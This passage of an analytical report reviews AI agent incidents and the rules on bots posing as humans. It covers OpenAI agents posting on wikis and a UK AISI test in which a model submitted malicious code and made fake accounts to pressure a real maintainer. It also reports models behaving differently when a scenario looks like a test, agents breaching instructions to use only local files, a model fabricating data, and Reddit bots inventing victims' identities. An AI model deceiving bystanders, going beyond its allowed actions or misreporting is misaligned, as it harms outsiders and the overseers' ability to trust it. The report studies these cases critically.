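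Wikimedia said only that the agents may have contributed to the outage, but some coverage went further. A Reuters story published in Business Standard, *OpenAI's agents possibly tied to data service disruption in May* (2026), reported that the agents' visits and queries seemed to have triggered it. The service is busy and public, with many other users, so the agents could have been a minor factor or no factor at all.

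Wikimedia found no evidence that agents had used its systems to coordinate, or that anyone had compromised its systems or data. But the investigation focused on OpenAI's agents, so the results can't show whether other companies' agents behaved better.

Wikipedia's bot policy didn't help much here. It is written for operators who want a bot to edit and can ask for permission first. If OpenAI had told its agents only to read, nobody at the company would have thought to request approval. A developer whose agents are meant only to read needs to block them from editing, and to watch for edits in case the block fails.

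In its statement, Wikimedia demanded that AI companies run their systems so that non-profit site owners "can easily identify, and choose how they interact with our services". Deckelmann also complained about the effort it took to investigate the activity and identify who was behind it. If OpenAI's requests had carried a reliable label, Wikimedia could have slowed them down in May and counted them afterwards without a special investigation.

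The label would have to come from the developer's network rather than from the agent. On DseWiki, many agents said they were connected with OpenAI, but moderators had no way to check. An agent trying to hide could also leave its label off.

OpenAI told Reuters that it appreciated the "detailed findings" and was working with Wikimedia to analyse the activity. This co-operation is useful, but it began after Wikimedia's staff had done the initial investigation.

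### A British test reaches a real maintainer

OpenAI both built its model and ran the agents. In a July 2026 test, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, ran Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had developed. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer.

The institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no harm resulted. That is good news for the software's users, but it doesn't fully settle whether the maintainer was harmed, since dealing with invented people who want their code accepted can take hours even if the maintainer refuses.

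The institute ran the test, so as the operator it was responsible for making sure that the agent couldn't reach people who had nothing to do with the test. The agent had internet access, and the model's cyber safeguards were off. Testers have a good reason to run a model without its safeguards, because a refusal would hide what the model can do. But they most need to restrict a model's access to the outside world when its safeguards are off. The institute could, for instance, have put a copy of the project on a closed network and had a colleague or another program play the maintainer.

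A closed test is less realistic, and an agent might behave differently if it noticed it was in one. In *Wikimedia Says Rogue AI Agents Abused its Platforms* (Muncaster, 2026), Bri Frost of the cybersecurity company Cloud Range recommended testing agents in a "realistic environment" before giving them credentials or tools. That is sensible advice, but developers and testers shouldn't use someone else's project as that environment without the person's agreement.

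Anthropic was responsible for the model's conduct, which it called "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The missing safeguards don't fully excuse that conduct. A developer might expect a model without safeguards to write an attack when asked, but would still hope that it wouldn't deceive a bystander.

When the institute later replayed the scenario, telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person didn't make it attack less often. When the researchers asked the model separately, it often answered that attacking would be harmful. An operator therefore couldn't have protected the maintainer by adding a warning to the instructions. A model's good answers about ethics are also poor evidence of what it will do during a task.

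Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but their output also stated more often that they were being tested. Anthropic may have improved the models' behaviour, or the models may behave better when a scenario looks like a test. It is hard to separate these explanations using the replays, because a model's behaviour in an apparent test is weak evidence of how it would treat a real maintainer.

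The tester and the developer had separate failures to correct. If the institute had blocked internet access, the maintainer would have been safe even from a badly behaved model. But Anthropic would still have had a model that deceives people, and other customers might run it with internet access.

### Who should have told whom?

The owner of an affected site has the most urgent need to know. DseWiki's owner needed to find the remaining posts, check whether the agents had changed anything else, and close the gap that let them in. A private email from OpenAI would have been enough to start with. Four days after OpenAI publicly confirmed the incident, Helmut Leitner, a retired software developer in Austria who hosts DseWiki and five other affected wikis, told Satter and Seetharaman that the company had not been in touch.

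OpenAI had reasonable excuses for missing a chemistry wiki with 30 edits, but not for missing DseWiki, which its employees had apparently visited. It could say that it didn't yet know which sites its agents had used. It was searching about 50 petabytes of records, according to Bot Mutiny, and many of the sites were old and obscure. Reuters wrote to the owners of several and got no answer. But OpenAI warned more than 100 organisations later that month, so it was able to contact people once it had decided to.

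Other website owners also needed to know, because the same agents might have been on their sites. Volunteers found more sites where the agents had been within hours of the researchers' report, and Wikimedia began its investigation after reading the news. If OpenAI had published the agents' usernames and typical phrases in June, both could have started two months earlier. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the researchers' report, told Axios that OpenAI should have reported the incident immediately.

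Publishing a detailed report immediately, though, can teach other people how to abuse the same sites before their owners have fixed them. Security researchers usually warn the owner privately, allow some time for repairs and then publish. OpenAI could have done the same, and left out the details that would help an attacker.

In the British test, the institute was the right body to contact the maintainer, because it ran the agent and knew what the agent had done. It also needed to report the agent's fake accounts to the site that hosted them, so that the site could remove them. Anthropic had no direct relationship with the maintainer. Its duty was to warn others using the same model in similar conditions, and it needed the institute's records to do so.

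Records matter because a site owner usually sees only the result. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends what incident reports should include and what developers and deployers should keep for investigators. It emphasizes the tools an agent used and its written reasoning, which can help show why something went wrong. The researchers who studied DseWiki could read the agents' messages but not the instructions or reasoning behind them. They could only infer that OpenAI had forbidden the agents to post, which someone at OpenAI could look up.

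### OpenAI's disclosure framework

On 16 September, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which it had promised on 5 September. The framework covers how the company tracks, investigates and discloses cases of misalignment. It came with reports on six incidents.

Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, explain the procedure. Any employee can flag a suspected case, and the safety and alignment teams review it. They then put it on one of three tracks:

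- If a case is ready for disclosure, OpenAI will publish it within six business days.
- If it needs a minor investigation, OpenAI will publish it within 12 business days.
- If it needs a larger investigation, publication will take longer. This track will generally cover complex cases that involve third parties.

OpenAI may publish a first notice before it finishes investigating, but legal and security obligations can delay the details. Employees who want to disclose an incident and are overruled can take the matter to senior leadership.

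If the framework had existed in June and the clock had started on the 22nd, when the posting on DseWiki stopped, the public would have heard by 30 June on the fastest track and by about 8 July on the second. Both dates are before 19 July, when, according to Willison, OpenAI discovered the Hugging Face break-in. But DseWiki belonged to a third party, so OpenAI could have put the case on the slowest track, which has no fixed deadline.

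A better rule would set a short deadline for privately notifying an affected site and let the full public report follow later. Outsiders most need a quick warning, but investigating harm to them takes longer because the company has to find out what happened on systems it doesn't control.

The six incidents show that the framework can make public what would otherwise have stayed inside OpenAI. In one, agents working together uploaded a workbook to public hosting services despite instructions to use only local files. In another, a model fabricated earnings data after failing to find the real figures. OpenAI took about 11 months to publish the earliest incident, which dated from the previous October.

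Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, told Axios that the industry had no common framework with explicit disclosure standards and that the company was acting voluntarily. Chen also said the incidents happened because OpenAI hadn't had enough security controls and its models had improved faster than it expected. The inadequate controls make it harder to treat the agents' behaviour as an unforeseeable accident. Many security experts said that basic controls could have prevented a lot of these incidents.

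### What European law requires

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires some AI developers to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities, without undue delay. It applies to companies that provide general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", which broadly means the most capable ones. Under the Act, an incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment.

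The deadlines of 15 days, or two for the most severe incidents, come from a code of practice that helps companies show they comply with the Act, though Nolan places them in Article 55 itself. OpenAI has signed the code. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, the code allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, counted from when the company becomes aware of the incident.

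On 7 September the Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki, but it wouldn't say when the report arrived, so outsiders can't check whether OpenAI met a deadline. If employees knew on 22 June, a 15-day deadline would have fallen on 7 July. If the company first learned of the incident in late August, a report in early September could have been on time.

It also isn't clear that any deadline applied. The Next Web argues that a dormant wiki full of agents' posts doesn't clearly fit any of the code's categories. That seems right, unless the attempts to tamper with the site amounted to a serious cybersecurity breach, and OpenAI denies that the attempts were hacking. A company may report an incident just to be safe, so filing a report doesn't show that a deadline applied.

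A timely report wouldn't necessarily have helped DseWiki's owner either. The code sets deadlines for reporting to regulators, and those reports don't go to the public. A regulator could pass on a warning, but a volunteer who runs an old wiki can't count on it. The duty is better suited to helping officials spot a pattern across many incidents than to getting one website cleaned up.

The United States had no law that required OpenAI to disclose the wiki incident, according to Nolan. Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog the Midas Project, said the transparency laws passed there so far wouldn't cover such events, and called for broader ones. After the Hugging Face break-in, two members of Congress had asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. One of them, Pat Ryan, said the company had refused to answer.

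### Who paid for the clean-up?

DseWiki's operator spent hours cleaning up, according to Leitner. He said it was important not to blame the AI, because responsibility lay with "the people and organizations behind it". But the operator did the work without their help, at least until September.

Wikimedia lost staff and volunteer time, as well as server capacity. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, reports the foundation's complaint that employees increasingly have to "clean up the mess left behind by AI agents". The foundation hasn't estimated OpenAI's share of the cost. It reported in 2025 that bots had driven a 50 per cent rise in bandwidth use since 2024, but that figure covers many companies' bots and predates these incidents. The cost of the May outage would be just as hard to divide, because Wikimedia doesn't know how much the agents contributed to it.

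OpenAI also had large costs. According to Bot Mutiny, it told Australian officials that agents had accessed another government website and that reviewing its own records was costing more than US$500,000 a day. Most of that money pays for finding out what its agents did, and it doesn't compensate the owners of the sites they used.

Compensating a small site would be cheap. Suppose the clean-up of DseWiki took 40 hours and the operator's time was worth $50 an hour. The total would be $2,000, which OpenAI would spend on its review in less than six minutes. The company could offer standard payments for such work without admitting that it had broken any law, and without making volunteers prove in court which agent made each edit.

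Greig reports that on the day Wikimedia published its findings, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued in a Politico interview that people should accept some harm in return for AI's benefits. Even someone who agrees with him could object that in these cases OpenAI gets much of the benefit from testing and training its agents, while the harm fell on others, such as the operator of DseWiki, who received several thousand pages of answers to an unrelated exam.

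## What changes when a bot poses as a human?

A bot that poses as a human avoids the rules for bots, because those rules apply only to accounts that people know are automated. On Wikipedia, for example, a bot with a human name gets the warnings written for well-meaning people until somebody realizes that it is a bot.

That treatment assumes someone cares about the account. A warning works on people who feel embarrassed, or who don't want to lose an account they have spent years on. An agent can reply politely and carry on, and its operator may never read the warning. A regular member who is banned loses their history and standing, but the operator of a disguised bot can switch to another account. Researchers from the University of Zurich started with 34 accounts when they secretly ran AI bots on Reddit in 2024 and 2025. According to Ho, in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed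 secret AI bots in forum*, Reddit hid the posts of 21 of them within two weeks, and the researchers continued with the other 13.

A bot's reputation is misleading too. Reddit users earn "karma" when others vote for their posts. The Zurich accounts earned more than 10,000 karma for their comments, according to *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' draft report. The score showed that readers liked the comments, but some described experiences nobody had had.

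### Four deceptions

The word "impersonation" covers several different things, and they don't all harm the same people:

- A bot poses as an invented person. One Zurich account claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape. The agent that made fake accounts to pressure a software maintainer in the UK AI Security Institute's test did something similar.
- A bot poses as a particular person, such as a moderator. OpenAI's agents discussed doing this on DseWiki, though discussing it isn't proof that they did it. A real moderator can at least log in and deny having written a message.
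- A bot acts under a false operator's name. The nearest documented case is a security hole on Moltbook. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, describes how it let people post as any registered agent. Readers could then have blamed the agent's owner for a stranger's post. It isn't clear whether anyone used the hole to frame an owner.
- A human poses as a bot. Li also reports that Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, investigated viral screenshots that seemed to show Moltbook's agents becoming conscious. He traced several to human marketing accounts or to posts that had never existed.

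In *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, a moderator told Retraction Watch that the Zurich accounts had broken Reddit's rule against misleading impersonation because they claimed to be a Black man and a sexual assault survivor. This is a reasonable reading, but such a rule works best when a real victim can complain, and there is no real person behind an invented survivor to do so.

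### How many of Moltbook's agents had human help?

Li, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, tried to estimate human involvement on Moltbook from the timing of posts. An agent that checks the site on a timer should post at fairly regular intervals, while a person who tells it to post immediately disturbs the pattern. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation:

coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps between posts ÷ average gap

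Li classified accounts scoring below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced. Euronews (2026) reported results from an earlier version of the analysis, which differ a lot from the later results.

| Timing of posts | Earlier version, over 91,000 posts | Later version, 226,938 posts |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | 27% | 15.3% |
| In between | 37% | 29.9% |
| Irregular | 37% | 54.8% |

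Li attributes the change to a longer observation period and to leaving comments out of the timing calculation.

The figure of about 55 per cent is a share of accounts, not of activity on Moltbook, and it covers only the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts. The other 46,094 accounts, 82 per cent of the total, had posted too little to classify. The 5,387 irregular accounts make up just under 10 per cent of all accounts in the data. "Human-influenced" doesn't mean that a human wrote the posts, since a person may have told the agent to post something and the model may have written every word.

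Timing can also mislead. Suppose an agent posts every four hours from a laptop, and its owner switches the laptop off for a day. The gaps between its five posts are 4, 4, 4 and 28 hours. The standard deviation, 12 hours, divided by the average, 10 hours, gives a score of 1.2, so the agent counts as human-influenced, although nobody told it what to post. Li acknowledges that hosting problems could have this effect, and that the study had no posts of known origin to test the method on.

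*Form Without Function* (2026) gives a stronger reason for doubt. It covers posts and comments by the 100 busiest Moltbook accounts that were still active near the end of its data collection. Of these accounts, 99 had irregular timing, but their typical gaps were under four minutes, and many were under one minute. The busiest account acted 58,995 times, with a median gap of 0.012 seconds. No human posts that fast, so irregular timing can't by itself show that a person was involved.

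Li's main check on the method was a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to log their agents in again. Among authors who posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7 per cent had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 per cent overall. This would be expected if people who were actively prompting their agents returned first. However, the overall figure matches the earlier version of the analysis, while the later version gives 54.8 per cent. Li also attributes a rise in regular posting over the next few days to timer-driven agents not needing to be set up again, which contradicts the description of the restart.

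Humans probably prompted many of Moltbook's agents, but 54.8 per cent is not a reliable measure of how many. It is also little help in judging any particular post. Someone who wants to publish an insult can type it into Moltbook and claim the agent wrote it, and the victim would need the operator's records to disprove that claim.

### The Zurich experiment on r/changemyview

The University of Zurich researchers wanted to test whether AI could change the minds of people who didn't know they were talking to it. They chose r/changemyview, a subreddit with nearly four million users, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes the poster's mind, the poster awards it a "delta". The subreddit bans undisclosed AI-generated content.

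The experiment ran for four months, from November 2024 to March 2025. The AI accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*.

The researchers' software first filtered out posts that needed knowledge of events after 2023. It then randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three methods. In the "generic" method, the models received only the post. In the "personalised" method, they also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had guessed from the poster's last 100 posts and comments. The "community aligned" method used a model trained on comments that had earned deltas.

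For each post, the software generated 16 candidate replies, and a language model picked the winner in a knockout tournament. The software waited at least ten minutes before posting it; an instant, carefully argued answer might have looked suspicious.

Many replies included an invented life story. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes the supposed rape survivor, who gave his age at the time and said the abuse had happened two decades earlier. Another account criticised Black Lives Matter "as a Black man", and a third claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. The Decoder found others posing as doctors, lawyers and veterans, and one that argued against a ban on paid surrogacy while claiming to have been a surrogate mother.

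In the instructions for guessing people's traits, the researchers also falsely told the model that the users had given informed consent and agreed to donate their data, as 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* shows. They probably did this to stop the model from refusing.

The researchers consulted a university ethics committee in April 2024. According to the CMV Mod Team's *META* (2025), the post in which the moderators told members about the experiment, the committee had authorised arguments based on people's values. The researchers later switched to personalised arguments and specially trained models without asking the committee again.

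A researcher read every comment before it went online, so the team couldn't blame the models for the invented survivors the way the operator of an unsupervised agent might try to.

### Did the accounts change people's minds?

The draft report gives these success rates:

| Source of the comment | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI, personalised | 18.0% | 13–25% |
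| AI, generic | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| AI, community aligned | 9.0% | 5–14% |
| Human users | 2.7% | 2–3% |

The gap between AI and human comments is large, but the experiment doesn't show that AI argues several times better than people. The human figure includes every direct reply to a post, however hasty, while each AI comment was chosen over 15 other candidates. The draft also makes a fairer comparison, between the AI and individual users who had made at least 30 comments. The personalised method did better than about 99 per cent of those users.

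The AI could also invent whatever experience suited the discussion, while an honest human can only describe experiences they have had. None of the three methods tested the effect of these stories separately, so we can't tell from the results whether the arguments or the lies persuaded people.

The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, because the rest had since disappeared. If people who hadn't changed their minds were more likely to delete their posts, the published rates are too high. But this alone probably doesn't explain the result. Even if none of the missing posts had produced a delta, the personalised method would have succeeded about 8 per cent of the time, assuming deletions were spread evenly across methods.

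Personalisation raised the success rate by only 1.2 percentage points over the generic method, well within the margin of error. The researchers had profiled strangers without their consent and found almost no evidence that doing so helped.

A delta also doesn't prove that someone's view changed for good. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) measured attitudes directly in an experiment with 3,160 participants. A chatbot argued against some participants' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally, without revealing its aim. After eight weeks, this had shifted opinion by the equivalent of about one percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation shifted it by 21 points. Kalla's chatbot hid its purpose rather than posing as a person, and people go to r/changemyview to hear counterarguments, so the two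 experiments don't contradict each other. But Kalla's result is a good reason not to assume that secrecy makes AI more persuasive.

### Did nobody notice?

According to the draft report, users "never raised concerns" that AI might have written the comments. The researchers concluded that networks of AI accounts could blend into online communities.

The silence is weaker evidence than it looks, because the subreddit's rules seem to have discouraged people from voicing such suspicions. In their announcement, the moderators assured members that Rule 3 wouldn't stop them from discussing the fake accounts under that post, which suggests that the rule normally would. A suspicious member could have reported a comment to the moderators privately, but the researchers wouldn't have seen the report.

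Reddit's systems detected the bots better than its users did. Besides hiding 21 accounts early on, Reddit had identified most of the researchers' accounts before the researchers disclosed the experiment, a spokesperson told Research Live (*Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*). The detection stopped most of the accounts but didn't lead anyone to the university. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, said the company hadn't known about the experiment, which is plausible because software can flag an account as fake without revealing who runs it or why.

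### What happened to the complaints

The researchers contacted the moderators in March 2025, after they finished posting. They apologised for breaking the rule against AI-generated comments but argued that the subject was important enough to justify doing so. They also sent a list of their accounts and a draft of the results.

The moderators complained to the university and asked it to oppose publication, apologise publicly, review how it had approved the study and require researchers to get moderators' permission in future. The chair of the ethics committee replied that the principal investigator had received a formal warning and that the committee would apply stricter scrutiny. But the university considered the risks minimal and the findings important, and said that suppressing them would be disproportionate.

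On 26 April, the moderators told the subreddit what had happened. They listed 13 accounts and locked the accounts' comments, but left the comments up so that members could read them in context. Two days later, Lee called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and said Reddit was preparing formal legal demands. There is no public sign that a lawsuit followed. Reddit banned the accounts and removed their comments. This kept the comments from misleading new readers but made it harder for members to check what they had replied to.

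The researchers at first refused to withhold the paper, according to The Atlantic's *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’* (2025). Within days of the public announcement, they agreed to withhold it. They later offered a "full and deeply felt apology" and said they had permanently stopped using the data.

| Body | What it did | What it could not do |
|---|---|---|
| Subreddit moderators | Exposed the accounts, locked their comments, complained to the university | Discipline the researchers or stop the paper |
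| Reddit | Banned the accounts, removed their comments, threatened legal action | Obtain damages or an enforceable order without a court |
| University ethics committee | Advised changes beforehand, promised stricter reviews afterwards | Reject the study or forbid publication |

The university also issued the formal warning, the only official penalty any individual is known to have received. Giving up the paper was a greater loss, and only the researchers could decide to do that. Public anger evidently persuaded them more than the committee's earlier advice had. Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* reports that the researchers had not followed the committee's recommendations, which included obeying the platform's rules and informing participants as much as possible.

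All this happened without the researchers' names becoming public. The university wouldn't identify them, and the moderators removed comments that tried to name them. One researcher wrote to a colleague that they were receiving dozens of death threats. The university knew whom to warn, so members didn't need the names to get an explanation or an apology.

### The researchers' defence

The researchers argued that telling users about the AI would have ruined the experiment. Malicious operators don't ask for consent, and paid volunteers who know they are in a study may behave differently from people on a real forum. The researchers also called their 10 to 15 posts a day negligible on a subreddit that averaged 7,000, and said none of their comments advocated harmful positions.

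That last claim is hard to accept, because The Decoder reports that one account argued for killing people born with severe disabilities. The number of posts is also a poor measure of the harm. Someone who describes their own assault to an account posing as a fellow survivor can be hurt by the deception even if the account posted only a few times that day.

The argument about realism is better. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion using a downloaded copy of the subreddit, without experimenting on unwitting people. But that method is less realistic, because an archive can't show how a poster would have answered a new argument. Angeliki Kerasidou, a bioethicist at the University of Oxford, told Ho that deception in research can be justified when a study has high social value. She also called informed consent a cornerstone of research ethics and said researchers should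 involve the communities they study.

Even if the users had to remain unaware, the researchers could have asked the moderators privately before posting anything. The moderators say they would have refused, but that doesn't excuse the failure to ask. They had worked with other researchers before and might have suggested a less intrusive design. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's article proposed asking members in advance whether they would accept deceptive studies in general. Most might have said no, but those who agreed could have taken part without knowing when a study was under way.

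Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, worried that members of r/changemyview would no longer trust that they were talking to people. This harm extends to users who never read an AI comment. A real survivor who tells their story there may now have to convince readers that they are human.

### HermeneuticMind

The members of r/changemyview got an explanation because the researchers came forward. Wikipedia's editors got no such explanation for HermeneuticMind, the suspected agent that edited through residential proxies in March 2026. According to The Wikipedian, it shut down and the account was blocked. Unlike TomWikiAssist, it didn't admit to being an agent or name an operator.

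One editor argued that it makes no practical difference whether such an account is an agent or a human pretending to be one. That is true for blocking the account, since editors can stop bad edits without knowing who or what made them. But the difference matters if they want to know whether other accounts have the same problem, or whether the operator is careless or malicious. Disclosure laws and human checks are supposed to reveal earlier whether an account is a bot, but an operator who is hiding that has little reason to co-operate.

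Only the account was sanctioned. No employer could issue a warning, and there was no paper to withdraw. Volunteers still had to check the edits. If the operator returned under another name through a different proxy, the new account would seem to belong to someone in a different home. Blocking the old IP address might only inconvenience the stranger whose internet connection the agent had used.

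## Do labels and human checks solve the problem?

Labels and human checks can help users tell bots from people, but they don't show who runs a bot. A label marks a bot that its operator has declared. A human check requires a suspicious account to show that a person is behind it. A personhood credential shows that its holder is one distinct human without giving a name. An operator can satisfy all of these and still leave an injured user with no way to contact them.

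### Labels on declared bots

Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced a new label for bots on 25 March 2026 under the title "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)". TechSpot reported that Digg, which once hoped to rival Reddit, had shut down its app a few weeks earlier because it couldn't control a surge of bots.

A developer gets the label by registering the bot with Reddit. Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026) explains that registration is open to apps built on Reddit's own developer platform and to other automated accounts that follow the rules. Other users see the word "App" next to the account's name, but not who the developer is. According to Social Media Today, Huffman told users that the label means "you're interacting with a machine, not a person".

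That won't always be true. PPC Land (2026) points out that a volunteer moderator who uses a script for repetitive chores could get the label even if they type every comment themselves. Huffman acknowledged this grey area and indicated that Reddit would try to distinguish fully automated accounts from those a person still controls.

The easiest way for an operator to evade a labeling rule is to leave the bot unregistered, so a missing label is poor evidence that an account is human. Labels could even help hidden bots if users get used to them and start trusting every unlabeled account. Labels are more useful once a declared bot misbehaves, because a moderator can block it without a warning.

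### California's bot disclosure act

California has had a law against some undisclosed bots since 1 July 2019. California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* makes it unlawful to use a bot to communicate with someone in California online if all of the following are true:

- The person using the bot intends to mislead the other person about its artificial identity.
- The purpose is to knowingly deceive them about the content of the communication.
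- The aim is to encourage a purchase or sale, or to influence a vote in an election.

The person using the bot isn't liable under the section if they disclose that it is a bot. The disclosure must be clear, conspicuous, and reasonably designed to inform the people the bot talks to.

The act binds whoever uses the bot, including companies and government agencies. It doesn't impose these duties on the service providers of online platforms, as the law firm Akin Gump notes in *California’s New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* (2019). The ban applies "online", which the act defines as any public-facing website or app, including small forums. Some summaries say the act covers only sites with at least 10 million monthly US visitors, but that threshold is part of the separate definition of "online platform", a term the ban doesn't use.

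The limits on purpose matter much more. An agent that poses as a satisfied customer to sell headphones is covered, and so is one that poses as a neighbour to win votes for a candidate. The University of Zurich's bots that posed as survivors on Reddit would not have been covered, because they weren't selling anything or trying to influence an election. MJ Rathbun's attack on Scott Shambaugh would not have been covered either, even if the agent had claimed to be human.

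The act also requires intent. If an agent tells a customer that it is a person without being told to, its operator can argue that they never meant to mislead anyone. The act defines a bot as an account where "all or substantially all" of the actions or posts are not the result of a person, so an operator who writes a third of the posts by hand might not be using a "bot" under that definition.

The section doesn't set a fine or name an enforcer. The state attorney general and some local prosecutors can instead sue under California's Unfair Competition Law, which treats a breach of another statute as unfair competition and allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. A user can't collect these penalties merely for having unknowingly argued with a bot.

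The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025) would have widened the definition to include automated accounts and applications that a reasonable person could believe were human. A committee held the bill back on 29 August 2025, and the original wording remains in force.

### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's disclosure rules apply whether or not a sale or an election is involved. Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026 and divides the duties between "providers" and "deployers".

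Under the Act, a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The maker of the agent software can be a provider even if another company hosts the model. A deployer uses the system under its own authority, as a bot's operator usually does, but people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes are not deployers. The table summarises the duties most relevant to bots, using the text in the European Commission's *Article 50*.

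| Who | What they must do | Main exception |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI | This is already obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person |
| Provider | Mark generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect | The system only helps with standard editing, or doesn't substantially change the user's material |
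| Deployer | Disclose deepfakes | Evidently artistic or satirical works need only a less intrusive notice |
| Deployer | Disclose AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest | A human has reviewed the text, or it has gone through editorial control, and someone holds editorial responsibility |

People must get the information by the time they first interact with the system or are exposed to its output. There are also exceptions for some systems that the law authorises for fighting crime.

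*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), an amendment, gave providers whose systems were on the market before 2 August extra time, until 2 December 2026, to add the software-readable marks. That deadline has now passed. The amendment didn't delay the duty to tell people that they are talking to AI.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) mention agents, although the Act's text doesn't. The law firm William Fry reports that the guidelines' examples of interactive systems include bots on social networks. According to Lexgo's *AI & Transparency series*, an agent is covered if it can interact with people while doing its job, such as handling someone's correspondence. Another law firm, Stephenson Harwood, explains that simple rule-based automation is not covered. A script that only fixes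 links on Wikipedia would therefore fall outside the rule. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could read the Act more narrowly.

Under a draft from May, as Conventus Law describes it, if the provider can't reliably tell whether an agent will meet a person, the agent should identify itself wherever such contact is reasonably foreseeable. Contact with a person is almost always foreseeable on a public forum.

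Article 50 still leaves a large gap for hobbyists. The retired engineer who runs an OpenClaw agent on a radio forum is probably using it for a personal, non-professional purpose, so the deployer's duties don't apply to him. Article 50 also applies to providers of open-source software, and the guidelines expect providers to keep people informed throughout the system's life, whoever is using it. But an operator with the code on his own computer can delete the line that makes the agent identify itself.

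The engineer could become a provider himself if he changed the system enough and put it into service under his own name. The guidelines give the example of a company that modifies an existing system with new training data. Writing a personality file is a much smaller change, and it isn't clear that it would count.

Businesses have less room to avoid the rules, but their duty to disclose text is narrow too. It more clearly covers an agent's article about cancer rates than its opinion of someone's radio. The exception for reviewed text also requires a person or company to hold editorial responsibility for it, so a complainant at least has someone to ask for.

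A forum that only hosts other people's posts isn't a deployer. The Commission encourages such sites to preserve the marks on AI-generated content, but the Act doesn't require it. Marks in text are also easy to lose, since an operator can have another model rewrite a post before publishing it.

Which authority enforces the rules depends partly on who made the system. The EU's AI Office generally supervises systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, such as ChatGPT Agent, as well as AI built into very large platforms. National authorities supervise most other systems, which would normally include OpenClaw running on another company's model.

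### Reddit's checks on suspicious accounts

An operator who ignores disclosure laws won't register for a label either, so Reddit also looks for hidden bots. If technical signals or behaviour such as unusually fast posting suggest automation, Reddit may ask the account to confirm that a person is behind it. An account that fails may lose some access. Huffman said such requests would be rare. In March, Reddit was using Face ID and passkeys and considering other methods, according to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*.

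The methods show quite different things:

- A passkey is a digital key stored on a phone, computer or small hardware device. Its owner typically unlocks it with a touch, a fingerprint or their face. Reddit learns that a person probably did something physical, but can't tell whether the same person also did it for ten other accounts.
- World ID uses a scan of a person's iris to establish that they are a distinct individual. It can show this to Reddit without revealing a name.
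- An outside service can check a government ID. Reddit plans to use this only where the law requires it, as in the UK and Australia, and to avoid receiving the person's identity. Huffman called it "the least secure, least private, and least preferred" option.

A bot's operator can easily pass a passkey check by touching their phone when Reddit asks, even if the agent writes all of the account's posts. Huffman said Reddit only wants to know that a human runs the account, not who that person is. Reddit also allows AI-written text site-wide, although individual subreddits can ban it.

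Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) criticises Reddit for checking only accounts it already suspects. It argues that the Zurich accounts would have passed a check because each had a researcher behind it. That is true of a passkey check. But Novaknown gives Reddit too little credit for detection, since Reddit hid the posts of most of those accounts early on. A small research team would also have found it much harder to get all 34 accounts through a check that allowed each person only one.

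Checks can come too late because established accounts are cheap. On 2 November 2026, Novaknown found one seller offering Reddit accounts registered in 2022 for about 56 cents each. Another charged 20 cents for a custom comment from an older account. The buyer gets an account with an ordinary-looking history, and the spam may reach readers before Reddit notices a change in behaviour.

Reddit also uses automated detection to stop bots before users see them. In its March announcement, it said it removed an average of 100,000 bot accounts a day, a rate that predates the new policy. In June, PPC Land reported that the company was blocking up to 23 million spam views and revoking nearly 2 million inauthentic votes a day. Hutchinson (2026), in *Reddit reports more than 23 million daily spam views*, reported that as of July, Reddit's updated systems were stopping about 25,000 spam posts and comments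 a day, and users' exposure to spam had fallen by 20 per cent in a year.

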